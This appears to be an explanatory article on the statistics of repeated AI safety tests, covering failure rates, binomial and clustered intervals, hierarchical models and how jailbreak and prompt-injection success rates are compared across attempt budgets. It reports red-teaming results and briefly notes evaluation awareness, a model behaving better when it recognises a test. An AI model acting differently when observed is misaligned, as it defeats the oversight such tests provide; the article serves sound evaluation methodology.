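# Aggregating Repeated AI Safety Test Results When the Sampling Process Is Uncertain

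## What repeated safety tests measure and where their samples come from

An AI safety test gives an AI system a request or a task and records whether the system does something it should not, such as explaining how to build a weapon or deleting a user's files. Most current systems run on language models, which pick their words partly at random, so a system can refuse a request the first time and answer it fully the second. Evaluators therefore repeat their tests, sometimes more than a hundred times per request, and usually summarize the results as a single number, the share of attempts that went wrong.

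The failure rate in a repeated safety test may not predict how often the system will misbehave in use. The test requests may come from a list of threats, a collection of past failures, or an attacker's search, and often nobody recorded how they were chosen or how they relate to what users will send. Some evaluators and statisticians model the requests as a sample from a larger population. Others refuse to combine rates that measure different things, search for the worst requests instead of estimating an average, or report a range of rates instead of a single rate.

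### Prompts, runs, conditions and judges

A *prompt* is the text or task that the system receives, and a *run* is one output or one attempt at the task. A run's *condition* is everything else the evaluator sets: the tools the system may use, the system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's message), the safeguards around the model, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A *judge*, either a person or a program, decides whether the run counts as a failure. The *failure rate* is the probability that a run fails, either for one prompt or averaged over a stated set of prompts.

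*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the simplest version of this scheme. With the model, prompt and temperature fixed, it treats each output as a Bernoulli trial, scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and estimates the failure rate by the mean score. The paper warns that this mean is very sensitive to where the judge sets the boundary between a safe answer and one that merely isn't a refusal.

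Judges make mistakes, and when failures are rare the mistakes can swamp the signal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate the judge's verdict from the verdict that an ideal application of the rules would give. If the true failure rate is $\alpha$, the rate an evaluator should expect to observe is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

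where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. Put $\alpha = 0$ and FPR = 1%, and a system that never fails shows a failure rate of 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) contains a live case. The model's score for avoiding hateful output came out at 86.8%, down from 94.3% for its predecessor, and OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

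### Two layers of sampling

Chance affects safety test results in two ways. Outputs vary from run to run even when the prompt and condition are fixed, and the results also depend on which prompts and conditions the testers chose from all those they could have used.

The variation in outputs is easy to measure. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models flip between refusing and complying with the same prompt even at temperature 0, where a model should in principle always take the likeliest word: the average flip rate was 7.8% there and 19.4% at temperature 1. A single run put 7.6% of prompts in the wrong class. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) likewise found failures rising with temperature, from about 5.5% of runs at temperature 0. (That 5.5% would not show randomness by itself, since a prompt that fails every single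 time also raises the average. The flips are better evidence.)

An evaluator with enough computing budget can run the same prompts as many times as they like. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested 5,694 prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, first 5 times each and then, in a separate round, 150 times each. The share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. The extra runs revealed failures on more of the prompts, but no number of runs could show whether those prompts resemble what people type.

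That question concerns the other layer, the choice of prompts and conditions. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the fixed questions of a test, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger because it includes the chance involved in which questions were selected for the test, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the wider universe. Generalized accuracy still covers only questions similar to those in the test, and for a safety test these may be very different from the prompts and conditions of actual use. Readers of a safety figure usually want the rate in a *target population*, which is the set of prompts and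 conditions, with their frequencies, that someone wants to draw a conclusion about.

Generalizing from a test to the target population requires knowing the *sampling process*, which is how prompts, conditions and runs were chosen, stopped and reported. Published information about this process is limited. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) list studies that cut existing prompt collections down to 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, and complain that many authors document the selection badly or not at all.

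### How a test set can depart from use

Sometimes the selection method is known and clearly produces samples unlike ordinary use. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations built around cases where its existing models did badly, and stated that the error rates do not represent average traffic. In the harassment category, 17.8% of outputs broke policy. OpenAI also took recent, roughly representative conversations, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last turn, and estimated that about 0.056% of turns would count as potential violations of the harassment policy. For this one model and kind of harm, the first rate is about 300 times the second. The measures differ somewhat, and much of the gap probably reflects how rarely ordinary users' conversations come close to harassment, which the hard set does not measure. OpenAI calls its traffic estimate experimental and sometimes significantly biased, so the 0.056%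 may also be inaccurate.

In other tests the selection method is unknown, as with the undocumented subsets that Beyer and colleagues describe. An evaluator who inherits 50 prompts from such a study cannot tell whether the researchers chose them at random, removed easy prompts or removed badly written ones, and the same failure rate would need a different interpretation in each case.

Selection can also depend on results. An attacker may try many prompts and keep those that worked, and an evaluator may stop testing once a failure appears or publish only the striking cases. Chance then affects which results are included. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that tried each prompt 392 times (49 settings, 8 outputs each) and counted it as a success for the attacker if the judge rated the most harmful-looking output a success. They calculate that a prompt that produces a failure only 1%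 of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries. Selecting prompts this way would keep nearly every such prompt, although most new runs of those prompts would produce no failure.

Finally, test conditions may differ from real use even when the prompts are sound. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack against one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and varied only set-up details that a careful researcher might reasonably choose. The attack succeeded on 77% of prompts with the developer's recommended message format, 85% with the format from a popular software library, 71% with the model's weights compressed to 8 bits, and 47% with no system message. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 probably overstate violations in real use. OpenAI ran them offline and without the other layers of protection that surround the deployed model, and expects fewer violations in production. The opposite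 error is harder to rule out, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this evaluation awareness among the reasons why observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

These cases overlap. OpenAI's hard set was selected by a known process and does not represent actual use. The selection also depended on test results, although those results came from earlier models.

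### The binomial interval and the zero-failure rule

The standard way to express the uncertainty in a failure rate is the *binomial interval*. It is based on two assumptions: each of $n$ trials fails with the same probability $p$, and the trials are independent, so once $p$ is known, one trial's outcome doesn't help predict another's. If $x$ trials fail, the exact version, called the Clopper-Pearson interval, runs at the 95% level from the value of $p$ at which $x$ or more failures would have a probability of 2.5% to the value at which $x$ or fewer would. With 75 failures in 150 trials, Beyer and colleagues get an interval from 41.7% to 58.3%.

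When nothing fails, only the upper limit is of interest. The probability of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Medical researchers have long used this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody in a trial happened to suffer, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the exact version to AI safety tests: no harmful output in 520 prompts puts the 95% upper limit at 0.57%, and none in 2,100 puts it at 0.14%. The same paper turns the calculation around. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts has a 73% chance of a perfect score on a test of 313 prompts, and an evaluator would need about 3,000 to bring that chance below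 5%.

Both formulas assume independent trials with a common failure probability, but what this means depends on what counts as a trial. When an evaluator runs one prompt 50 times, each run is a trial. Independence is quite plausible if every run starts from a fresh session, and the interval describes that prompt under that condition. Beyer and colleagues instead treat each prompt as a trial and assume the model always gives the same answer when a prompt is repeated. Their interval describes new prompts, provided that these are drawn independently from the same distribution as the tested ones, and they note that real-world prompts may not be. Mixing the two kinds of trial can give a misleading result. Forty prompts with 50 clean runs each make 2,000 clean runs, for which $3/n$ would give 0.15%, but 50 runs of one prompt are not 50 independently sampled prompts, and failures tend to cluster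 by prompt.

### Risk and ambiguity

The binomial interval covers chance variation when the sampling process is known. Doubt about the process itself is a different kind of uncertainty, which decision theorists call ambiguity. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) illustrates it with two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One has 50 of each colour, and the other has an undisclosed mix. A player picks an urn and wins $100 if the ball drawn has a given colour. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the 50–50 urn whether the winning colour was red or black.

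No single probability fits both choices. Preferring the 50–50 urn when betting on red implies that red has a probability below one half in the other urn, and preferring it when betting on black implies the same of black, but the two probabilities have to add up to one. People who choose this way are responding to something other than the odds, and some of them kept their choices after careful reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls a prospect risky if its outcomes have known probabilities and ambiguous if those probabilities are unknown or only partly known. *Ambiguity* is therefore uncertainty about which probability distribution applies, as distinct from chance within a known distribution.

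Someone who drew from the undisclosed urn a few hundred times, replacing the ball each time, would soon know its mix. Running a single prompt repeatedly reveals its failure rate in the same way. The failure rate in use is harder to estimate, because the evaluator has to draw from an urn of prompts chosen by the test's designers to learn about a second urn, which holds the prompts users will send.

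### An invented data set

In this fictitious example, an evaluator runs each of 40 prompts 50 times under one condition, with a judge that makes no mistakes. Of the 2,000 runs, 60 fail. The prompts came in three batches.

| Batch | Origin of the prompts | Prompts | Runs | Failures | Failures on each failing prompt | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Written from a list of threats | 20 | 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 0.4% |
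| B | Kept because an earlier model failed them | 15 | 750 | 41 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 5.5% |
| C | Found by adversarial search | 5 | 250 | 15 | 7, 8 | 6.0% |
| All | | 40 | 2,000 | 60 | eight prompts in all | 3.0% |

Mixing sources like this is common. OpenAI says its challenging requests for GPT-6 Astra come partly from production and partly from human red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke failures.

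The evaluator can summarise the table in at least three arithmetically correct ways. The *pooled rate* counts every run equally and comes to 60/2,000, or 3%. The *any-failure rate* is the share of prompts that failed at least once in their 50 runs, which is 8 of 40, or 20%. The highest failure rate for any single prompt is 9 in 50, or 18%.

The any-failure rate means little without the number of runs. A prompt with failure rate $p$ fails at least once in $K$ runs with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, so a prompt that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing at least once in 5 runs and a 39% chance in 50. The 32 clean prompts are not known to be safe, because the zero-failure rule puts the upper limit on each one's failure rate near 6%. The 18% is also uncertain. It is the highest of 40 noisy figures, and its binomial interval runs from roughly 9% to 31% even before any allowance for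 having picked the highest.

Suppose the evaluator has to say whether the failure rate in use is below 1%. The binomial interval around the pooled rate, 2.3% to 3.8%, is entirely above 1%, but it treats the 2,000 runs as independent draws from use, even though eight prompts produced all 60 failures and 56 of those failures came from batches that somebody assembled by looking for failures. Batch A alone suggests that the rate is below 1%, while B and C suggest that it is not. How much each batch should count depends on how often users send requests like those in it and how often they send requests unlike any of the 40 prompts, and the runs provide no evidence about either frequency.

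## The case for treating the prompts as a sample and modelling them

Anyone who uses a failure rate to draw conclusions about untested prompts assumes something about how the tested prompts relate to the rest. Evaluators who favour modelling want to write that assumption down as a probability model, so that others can test parts of it against the data and argue about the rest. A model also gets more out of a small number of runs, because results on one prompt inform the estimate for another. This matters when runs are expensive, and *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single task in some tests can cost hundreds of dollars.

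### The variance of a mean over prompts

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this view to language models by assuming that the questions in a test are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The uncertainty of an average then has two parts.

Suppose an evaluator has $I$ prompts and runs each one $R$ times. Prompt $i$ has a true failure rate $p_i$ and an observed share of failures $\hat p_i$. A single run has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, so the share over $R$ independent runs varies around $p_i$ with variance $p_i(1-p_i)/R$. The true rates also vary from prompt to prompt, with variance $\sigma_B^2$. If $\sigma_W^2$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the population, the law of total variance gives $\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2/R$ for the variance of one observed share. Averaging over $I$ independently drawn prompts divides this by $I$:

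$$\text{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{I R}.$$

The first term comes from the choice of prompts and the second from the randomness of the outputs.

The spread of the observed shares already reflects both terms, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate them separately. In the invented data set, the 40 shares have a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points, and dividing by $\sqrt{40}$ gives a standard error of 0.98 points. Treating all 2,000 runs as independent gives $\sqrt{0.03 \times 0.97/2{,}000}$, or 0.38 points. Using the spread of the shares instead widens the 95% interval (the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) from about 2.3–3.7% to 1.1–4.9%.

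Statisticians call the larger figure a *clustered standard error*, with each prompt's runs forming a cluster. The choice of prompts accounts for about 87% of the variance, and further runs of the same 40 prompts would not reduce that part. Survey statisticians express the same effect of clustering as a *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as $1+\rho(R-1)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between runs in the same cluster. Here $\rho$ is about 0.115 and the design effect is about 6.6, so the 2,000 runs give roughly the same precision as 300 independent ones.

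The correction can be just as large in real tests. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, clustering by passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large. However, *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. With 40 prompts, the 0.98 may therefore be slightly low.

### Fixed prompts and similar prompts

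If the evaluator wants the average failure rate of only these 40 prompts, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty. The first term drops out, leaving a standard error of 0.36 points, so the smaller standard error is close to correct for this purpose.

This is NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full NIST report (AI 800-3), applies it to 22 language models and three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). Generalized accuracy has the wider intervals because it keeps the $\sigma_B^2/I$ term.

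They compare three methods. The simplest takes the standard deviation of the results across the $n$ questions and divides it by $\sqrt n$. For benchmark accuracy this gives intervals that are too wide, because differences between questions enter the calculation even though the questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy the intervals are valid, and running each question several times narrows them. The third method, a generalized linear mixed model, narrows them further. On GPQA-Diamond the methods gave similar estimates of accuracy and differed mainly in the width of the intervals.

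The extra precision comes from extra assumptions about how questions vary, and NIST claims it only for well-specified statistical models. A mixed model also separates two kinds of variation that an average hides: variation between questions and variation in the answers to a single question. A set of language models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Their answers to any one question were more consistent on the table-reading task than on the logical-fallacies task, but the table-reading questions differed more from one another. A safety evaluator would want the same information, because a system that always fails on 3% of prompts needs different repairs from one that fails 3% of the time on every prompt.

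### A hierarchical model step by step

A mixed model is a kind of *hierarchical model*, in which prompts belong to groups and the groups belong to a whole. For the invented data it could take this form, with $x_i$ the number of failures on prompt $i$:

$$x_i \sim \text{Binomial}(50,\,p_i), \qquad \text{logit}(p_i) = \mu + b_{\text{batch}(i)} + u_i,$$

$$b \sim \text{Normal}(0,\sigma_{\text{batch}}^2), \qquad u \sim \text{Normal}(0,\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2).$$

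The logit of a rate is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. It maps rates between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so any sum of effects corresponds to a possible rate. A prompt's logit is the overall mean $\mu$ plus a shift $b$ for its batch and a shift $u$ for the prompt itself. Each of the prompt's 50 runs then fails with the resulting probability $p_i$. Fitting the model means finding values that make the 40 observed counts likely. A Bayesian fit also needs *priors*, which are distributions describing what values the evaluator thought plausible before seeing the data.

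The two standard deviations control how much each prompt's estimate depends on the results from other prompts. If $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ were zero, every prompt in a batch would have the same rate. If it were very large, each prompt's estimate would depend only on its own runs. The value estimated from the data usually lies in between, which produces *partial pooling*, in which each estimate shrinks towards the average of its group, and shrinks more when the prompt has few runs.

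A simpler relative of this model allows a calculation by hand. Suppose the 40 true rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and ignore the batches for the moment. Matching the curve to the mean and the between-prompt variance in the data gives each prompt the estimate

$$\frac{\text{failures} + 0.23}{50 + 7.7}.$$

The worst prompt's estimated failure rate shrinks from 18% to 16%, while the estimate for a prompt with no failures rises from 0% to 0.4%. The upper limit for a prompt with no failures falls from about 6% to about 2%, because the other prompts now contribute evidence. If batches A and B are fitted separately, a prompt with no failures gets an estimate of 0.1% in A and 0.8% in B, despite identical records. Whether this is fair depends on how well a prompt's batch predicts its failure rate. Batch B holds prompts that made an earlier model fail,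 so a somewhat higher estimate there seems reasonable.

### What checking a model can reveal

The data show that the Beta model above is wrong. It predicts that about 10 of the 40 prompts should have failed between one and three times, but none did. The prompts either never failed or failed at least four times, which looks more like two groups than one smooth curve. The estimates of 0.4% and 2% for clean prompts are affected by the same error. A pooled rate would not reveal this kind of problem, because it makes no prediction about how failures are spread across prompts.

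Evaluators have found similar misfits in real data. Luettgau and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, ran four language models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of agents that use tools, with ten attempts per task and model. Most tasks were all successes or all failures, a pattern that a plain binomial model fits badly. The institute's *HiBayES* summary reports that a model that let each task's success rate vary according to a Beta distribution fit better on a measure of predictive accuracy. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, made a similar change on two other benchmarks and also found a markedly better fit. For data in two clusters, like the invented set, a mixture of several Beta distributions is a natural next step. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), such a mixture fitted to only 5 trials per task closely matched a reference built from 80.

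HiBayES is a software package for hierarchical models of this kind, but its first demonstration is less convincing than the GAIA analysis. Luettgau and colleagues scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. They estimated success rates of 47% for coding (95% interval 44–49%) and 84% for reasoning (83–85%). They also report that ordinary standard errors are much narrower than the model's intervals, but they are comparing one standard error with a 95% interval. An ordinary 95% interval for coding is about 44–50%, nearly the same as theirs. The two methods give similar results with thousands of questions, so the case for partial pooling has to come from small samples.

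The evidence there is better, though it needs some care. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results to see how much an estimate moves. The hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. However, a strong prior can make an estimate stable but wrong. Under the HiBayES prior for the coding and reasoning example, domains differ by roughly 0.1 on the logit scale, or about 2.5 percentage points near a rate of 50%, but the two domains turned out to be about 1.8 apart on that scale. With thousands of questions, the data easily outweigh such a prior, but with twenty they might not. Luettgau and colleagues answer the usual charge that priors are subjective by noting that they state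 theirs openly so that others can criticise them, and a reader can indeed find the problem with this one from the published equations.

### Modelling each prompt separately

A Bayesian analysis doesn't have to treat the prompts as a sample. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes a fixed set of prompts and estimates a separate probability for each, without pooling. It tests GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench collection. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it refused 98. After repeated sampling at temperature 1, the most probable number of requests with a refusal probability above 95% was 94, and there was at least one request that the model almost never refused.

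The first comparison slightly overstates what sampling revealed. Under the paper's prior, a request refused 50 times out of 50 still has about a 2% chance of a refusal probability below 95%. Over nearly 100 requests, that uncertainty alone lowers the expected count by about two. The finding that one request was almost never refused is more robust, and an average over the set would have hidden it.

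Separate priors cause more trouble when someone averages rare failures over many prompts. Longjohn and colleagues' prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary run with half a failure to every prompt. On the invented data, this adds 20 imaginary failures to the 60 real ones and raises the average failure rate from 3.0% to 3.9%. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, raises it to 4.8%. Partial pooling largely avoids this because the data determine how many imaginary failures to add.

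### Prompts that resemble one another

The variance formula treats prompts as independent draws, but people who write test prompts often produce several versions of one idea. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) groups such prompts automatically. A language model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings, and an algorithm clusters prompts whose embeddings are close. The paper's statistical model treats the number of clusters as unknown and assumes the attacker is equally likely to succeed with every prompt in a cluster.

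They tried this on four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities, with between 36 and 64 prompts per set. Two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, each answered every prompt 25 times. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Clustering cut the average prediction error by 4% to 73%. On attacks that try to make a model output disruptive terminal codes, the plain average success rate was 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia, which makes Mamba look clearly more vulnerable. The clustered estimates were 26% for Mamba and 24% for Pythia.

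(The same experiments show the effect of separate uniform priors. With no clustering, the estimated success rate for one attack on JavaScript packages rose from 4% to 7% on both models.)

The overall rate in this method is an average over clusters, so twenty rewordings of one request count no more than a single unusual request. That makes sense if the repetition reflects the test writers' habits, but less so if users also send that kind of request more often. If the five failing prompts in batch B were rewordings of one request, counting them as one would cut the overall failure rate from 3% to 1.5%. Keeping every prompt's weight but treating the five as one cluster would leave the rate at 3% and raise its standard error from 0.98 to about 1.8 percentage points.

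The intervals from this method also need careful reading. Mamba's clustered interval for the terminal-code attacks is 24–28%, narrower than the plain 22–40%, even though the analysis found fewer independent samples. This is probably because the overall rate averages only the clusters in the test, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from which clusters happened to be drawn. The interval therefore describes something closer to what NIST calls benchmark accuracy.

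### Reweighting to a known population

The result of a HiBayES analysis also depends on how much weight each group gets. Claude's pooled success rate is about 78% because reasoning questions outnumber coding questions by more than five to one. The hierarchical model puts overall performance at roughly two-thirds, halfway between the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues call the pooled figure an overestimate, but that is true only if coding and reasoning should count equally, which depends on what the system is for.

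When an evaluator knows the mix of requests in the target population, the answer is to use that mix. If a share $w_b$ of use resembles batch $b$, and the average failure rate in that batch is $\bar p_b$, the estimated rate in use is

$$\sum_b w_b\,\bar p_b.$$

Survey statisticians call this *post-stratification*, and pollsters use it when their respondents are older or better educated than the electorate. Suppose reliable logs showed that 90% of requests resembled batch A, 8% resembled B and 2% resembled C. The estimate would be 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.08 × 5.5% + 0.02 × 6.0%, or about 0.9%, less than a third of the pooled rate. Its standard error is about 0.4 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1% to 1.7%, and we can't tell whether the rate is below 1%. Even this interval is unreliable, because most of the weight falls on batch A, where a single prompt produced all the failures.

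A hierarchical model can give steadier batch rates for this sum, but each batch rate must be an average of the individual prompts' rates. Converting $\mu + b$ directly from the logit scale to a rate gives the rate of a typical prompt in the batch, which can be far below the average when a few prompts produce all the failures. In the invented data, the typical prompt never failed, while the average rate was 3%.

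Reweighting works only if the shares are right, the tested prompts in each batch fail about as often as the prompts they represent, and every kind of request in use belongs to some batch. An evaluator who doesn't know the shares can't calculate the sum, but may still be able to calculate a range.

### Is there a population of similar prompts?

Critics object that nobody sampled the prompts. Test writers rarely draw their questions from a list of similar questions, so the population behind generalized accuracy exists only in the analysis. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* argues that, for tests in general, larger question pools and tighter intervals improve conclusions about more items drawn in the same way, but not about differently worded items or deployment conditions.

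Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, partly defend treating the prompts as a sample. They argue that one can always define the population of questions so that a given benchmark counts as an independent sample from it. This makes the mathematics valid, but the population may be one that nobody cares about. They also concede that the argument fails for wording, because users determine how people phrase a question and the test writer's phrasings tend to resemble each other. They compared original test questions with sets of rewordings, using seven small open models on eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, accuracy on the original wording differed systematically from accuracy on the rewordings, by up to 15 points in either direction. These tests measured ability, and the effect on refusals could be a different size. Jo and Wilson propose generating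 many natural rewordings of each question and averaging over them, which replaces part of the assumption with something closer to actual sampling.

Modellers can also reply that their critics face the same problem. An evaluator who quotes a pooled rate as evidence about use assumes, without saying so, that the tested prompts represent use. With a model, a reader can at least see which population the interval describes. The interval of 1.1–4.9% describes a population of prompts with the same mix of batches as the test, and no group of users is likely to send that mix.

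The modellers are right about anyone who quotes the pooled 3% as the rate in use. Their reply doesn't apply to an evaluator who reports the three batches separately and gives no overall rate, because that evaluator doesn't need to treat the prompts as a sample.

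## The case against combining rates that measure different things

An evaluator who reports the three batches of the invented data set separately would publish 0.4%, 5.5% and 6.0%, with no combined rate. Chouldechova and colleagues argue in detail for this kind of restraint with the *attack success rate*, the failure rate when someone is deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. They object to comparing such rates across systems or attack methods without checking that they measure the same thing. The objection also applies to pooling, because an average of rates that measure different things describes a mixture whose proportions nobody chose.

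### What a success rate estimates

An *estimand* is the quantity that an evaluator wants a rate to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues explain its importance with the example of a medical trial. Nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, however many patients took part, because adding patients only makes the two mismatched figures more precise.

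An attack success rate has a definite estimand only once the evaluator has fixed four things. These are the distribution of goals (which harmful requests, and how often each occurs), the criterion for success, the conditions (including the attacker's resources and the system's settings), and the rule for turning several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first three a *probabilistic threat model*. Let $P$ be a request drawn from the goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$, let $L(P)$ be the system's output, and let $s$ equal 1 if the output really meets the criterion. Two common rules then have these estimands:

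$$\alpha_{\text{one-shot}} = \Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[s(L(P))=1\big], \qquad \alpha_{\text{best of }K} = \Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{k\le K} s(L(P)_k)=1\Big].$$

The one-shot rate is the chance that a single output fails, and the best-of-$K$ rate is the chance that at least one of $K$ outputs fails, where "best" means best for the attacker. The any-failure rate in the invented data is a best-of-50 rate.

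They argue that a meaningful comparison requires *conceptual coherence*, meaning that the estimands are comparable and bear on the claim, and *measurement validity*, meaning that the reported rates measure those estimands. A confidence interval can be narrow even when neither condition holds.

Batches A, B and C each have a different goal distribution, so the pooled 3% is the rate for a mixture of 50% threat-list prompts, 37.5% earlier failures and 12.5% search results. Comparing systems by their pooled rates can therefore rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a second system fails 1% of runs in batch A and 4% in each of B and C. Its pooled rate is 2.5%, lower than the original system's 3%. But with the mix of use assumed earlier (90% like A, 8% like B and 2% like C), the second system fails more often, at 1.3% compared with about 0.9%.

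### One output against the best of 392

The main case study is a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model. A new method scored 0.89 and an established one 0.31. The researchers judged one output per request for the established method, but for the new one they judged the most harmful-looking of 392 outputs. Under these rules, if every request had a 1% failure rate with both methods, the established method would be expected to score about 0.01 and the new one about 0.98. Some of the gap between 0.31 and 0.89 may be real, but the two scores alone are not enough to determine how much. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, scoring the established method on 392 of the 500 prompt variants it produces along the way.

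They also reran part of the study, drawing 49 outputs per request under each setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as temperature rose. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but raised the chance of success for others slightly above zero, and that spread raises a best-of-many rate. If one system always fails on 2% of requests and never on the rest, and another fails 2% of the time on every request, both have a one-shot rate of 2%, but their best-of-50 rates are 2% and 64%.

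Another study compared 17 attack methods by their best result in about 50 attempts, but gave the unmodified requests only one attempt each. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 attempts on Llama 2 7B Chat, at temperature 2.0, and got a success rate of 0.83. The first study's best method had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others were below 0.6. The comparison is rough because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge. The 0.83 may also be inflated by judge errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, a request that never produces a harmful output still has a 39% chance of being flagged at least once in 50 attempts. Even so, the single-attempt baseline was clearly too weak. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that changing the attempt budgets of two attacks reversed their ranking, and it recommends testing unmodified requests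 with the same settings and budget as the attack.

The same effect appears in the invented data, which involve no attacker. The 40 prompts have an expected failure rate of 3% when each is scored on one run, about 11% when scored on the worst of 5 runs, and 20% when scored on the worst of 50.

Developers' published results make it easy to mistakenly compare rates that cover different numbers of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Against Meta's Muse Spark, they succeeded in 16.5% of cases within 15 attempts. Muse Spark's rate is about eight times Opus 5's 15-attempt rate, but it would seem more than eighty times as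 high if it were compared with Opus 5's single-attempt rate.

### Can one rate be converted into another?

If attempts were independent and every target equally hard, a one-shot rate $p$ would imply a best-of-$K$ rate of $1-(1-p)^K$. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that earlier model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but its prediction of 99% for a hundred is far too high. Some targets probably resist almost every attempt, so extra attempts against them achieve little.

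A model that lets the failure rate vary between requests can do better. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits such a model to results from a few attempts and predicts how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a given success rate. Evaluators who favour modelling can fairly say that rates measuring different things are comparable once someone states the assumption linking them and checks it at a larger attempt budget. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) suggests avoiding converting between rates by choosing several attempt budgets in advance and reporting the rate at each.

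Some rates that measure different things can be compared without a statistical model. On the same requests and settings, a system's best-of-$K$ rate can't be lower than its one-shot rate. So if system X's best-of-50 rate is below system Y's one-shot rate, X is safer under both rules. Chouldechova and colleagues call comparable estimands a necessary condition for a meaningful comparison. Read strictly, that condition would rule out this comparison, even though the inequality supports the conclusion.

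### Prompts that break no policy

Even when the estimands match, the test prompts may not represent the goals the evaluator had in mind. The study of 17 attack methods used 160 prompts that were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. In some categories, 80% to 94% of the unmodified prompts "succeeded" at the first attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and concluded that answering many of them, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps, would not violate any reasonable reading of the policies.

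They checked each of the ten prompts on political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. They judged that answering one prompt would clearly have broken the policy, while seven prompts were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Many of the prompts asked whether a model *could* write campaign material, without asking it to write any. The original study had reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often in this category, over 80% of the time, despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition.

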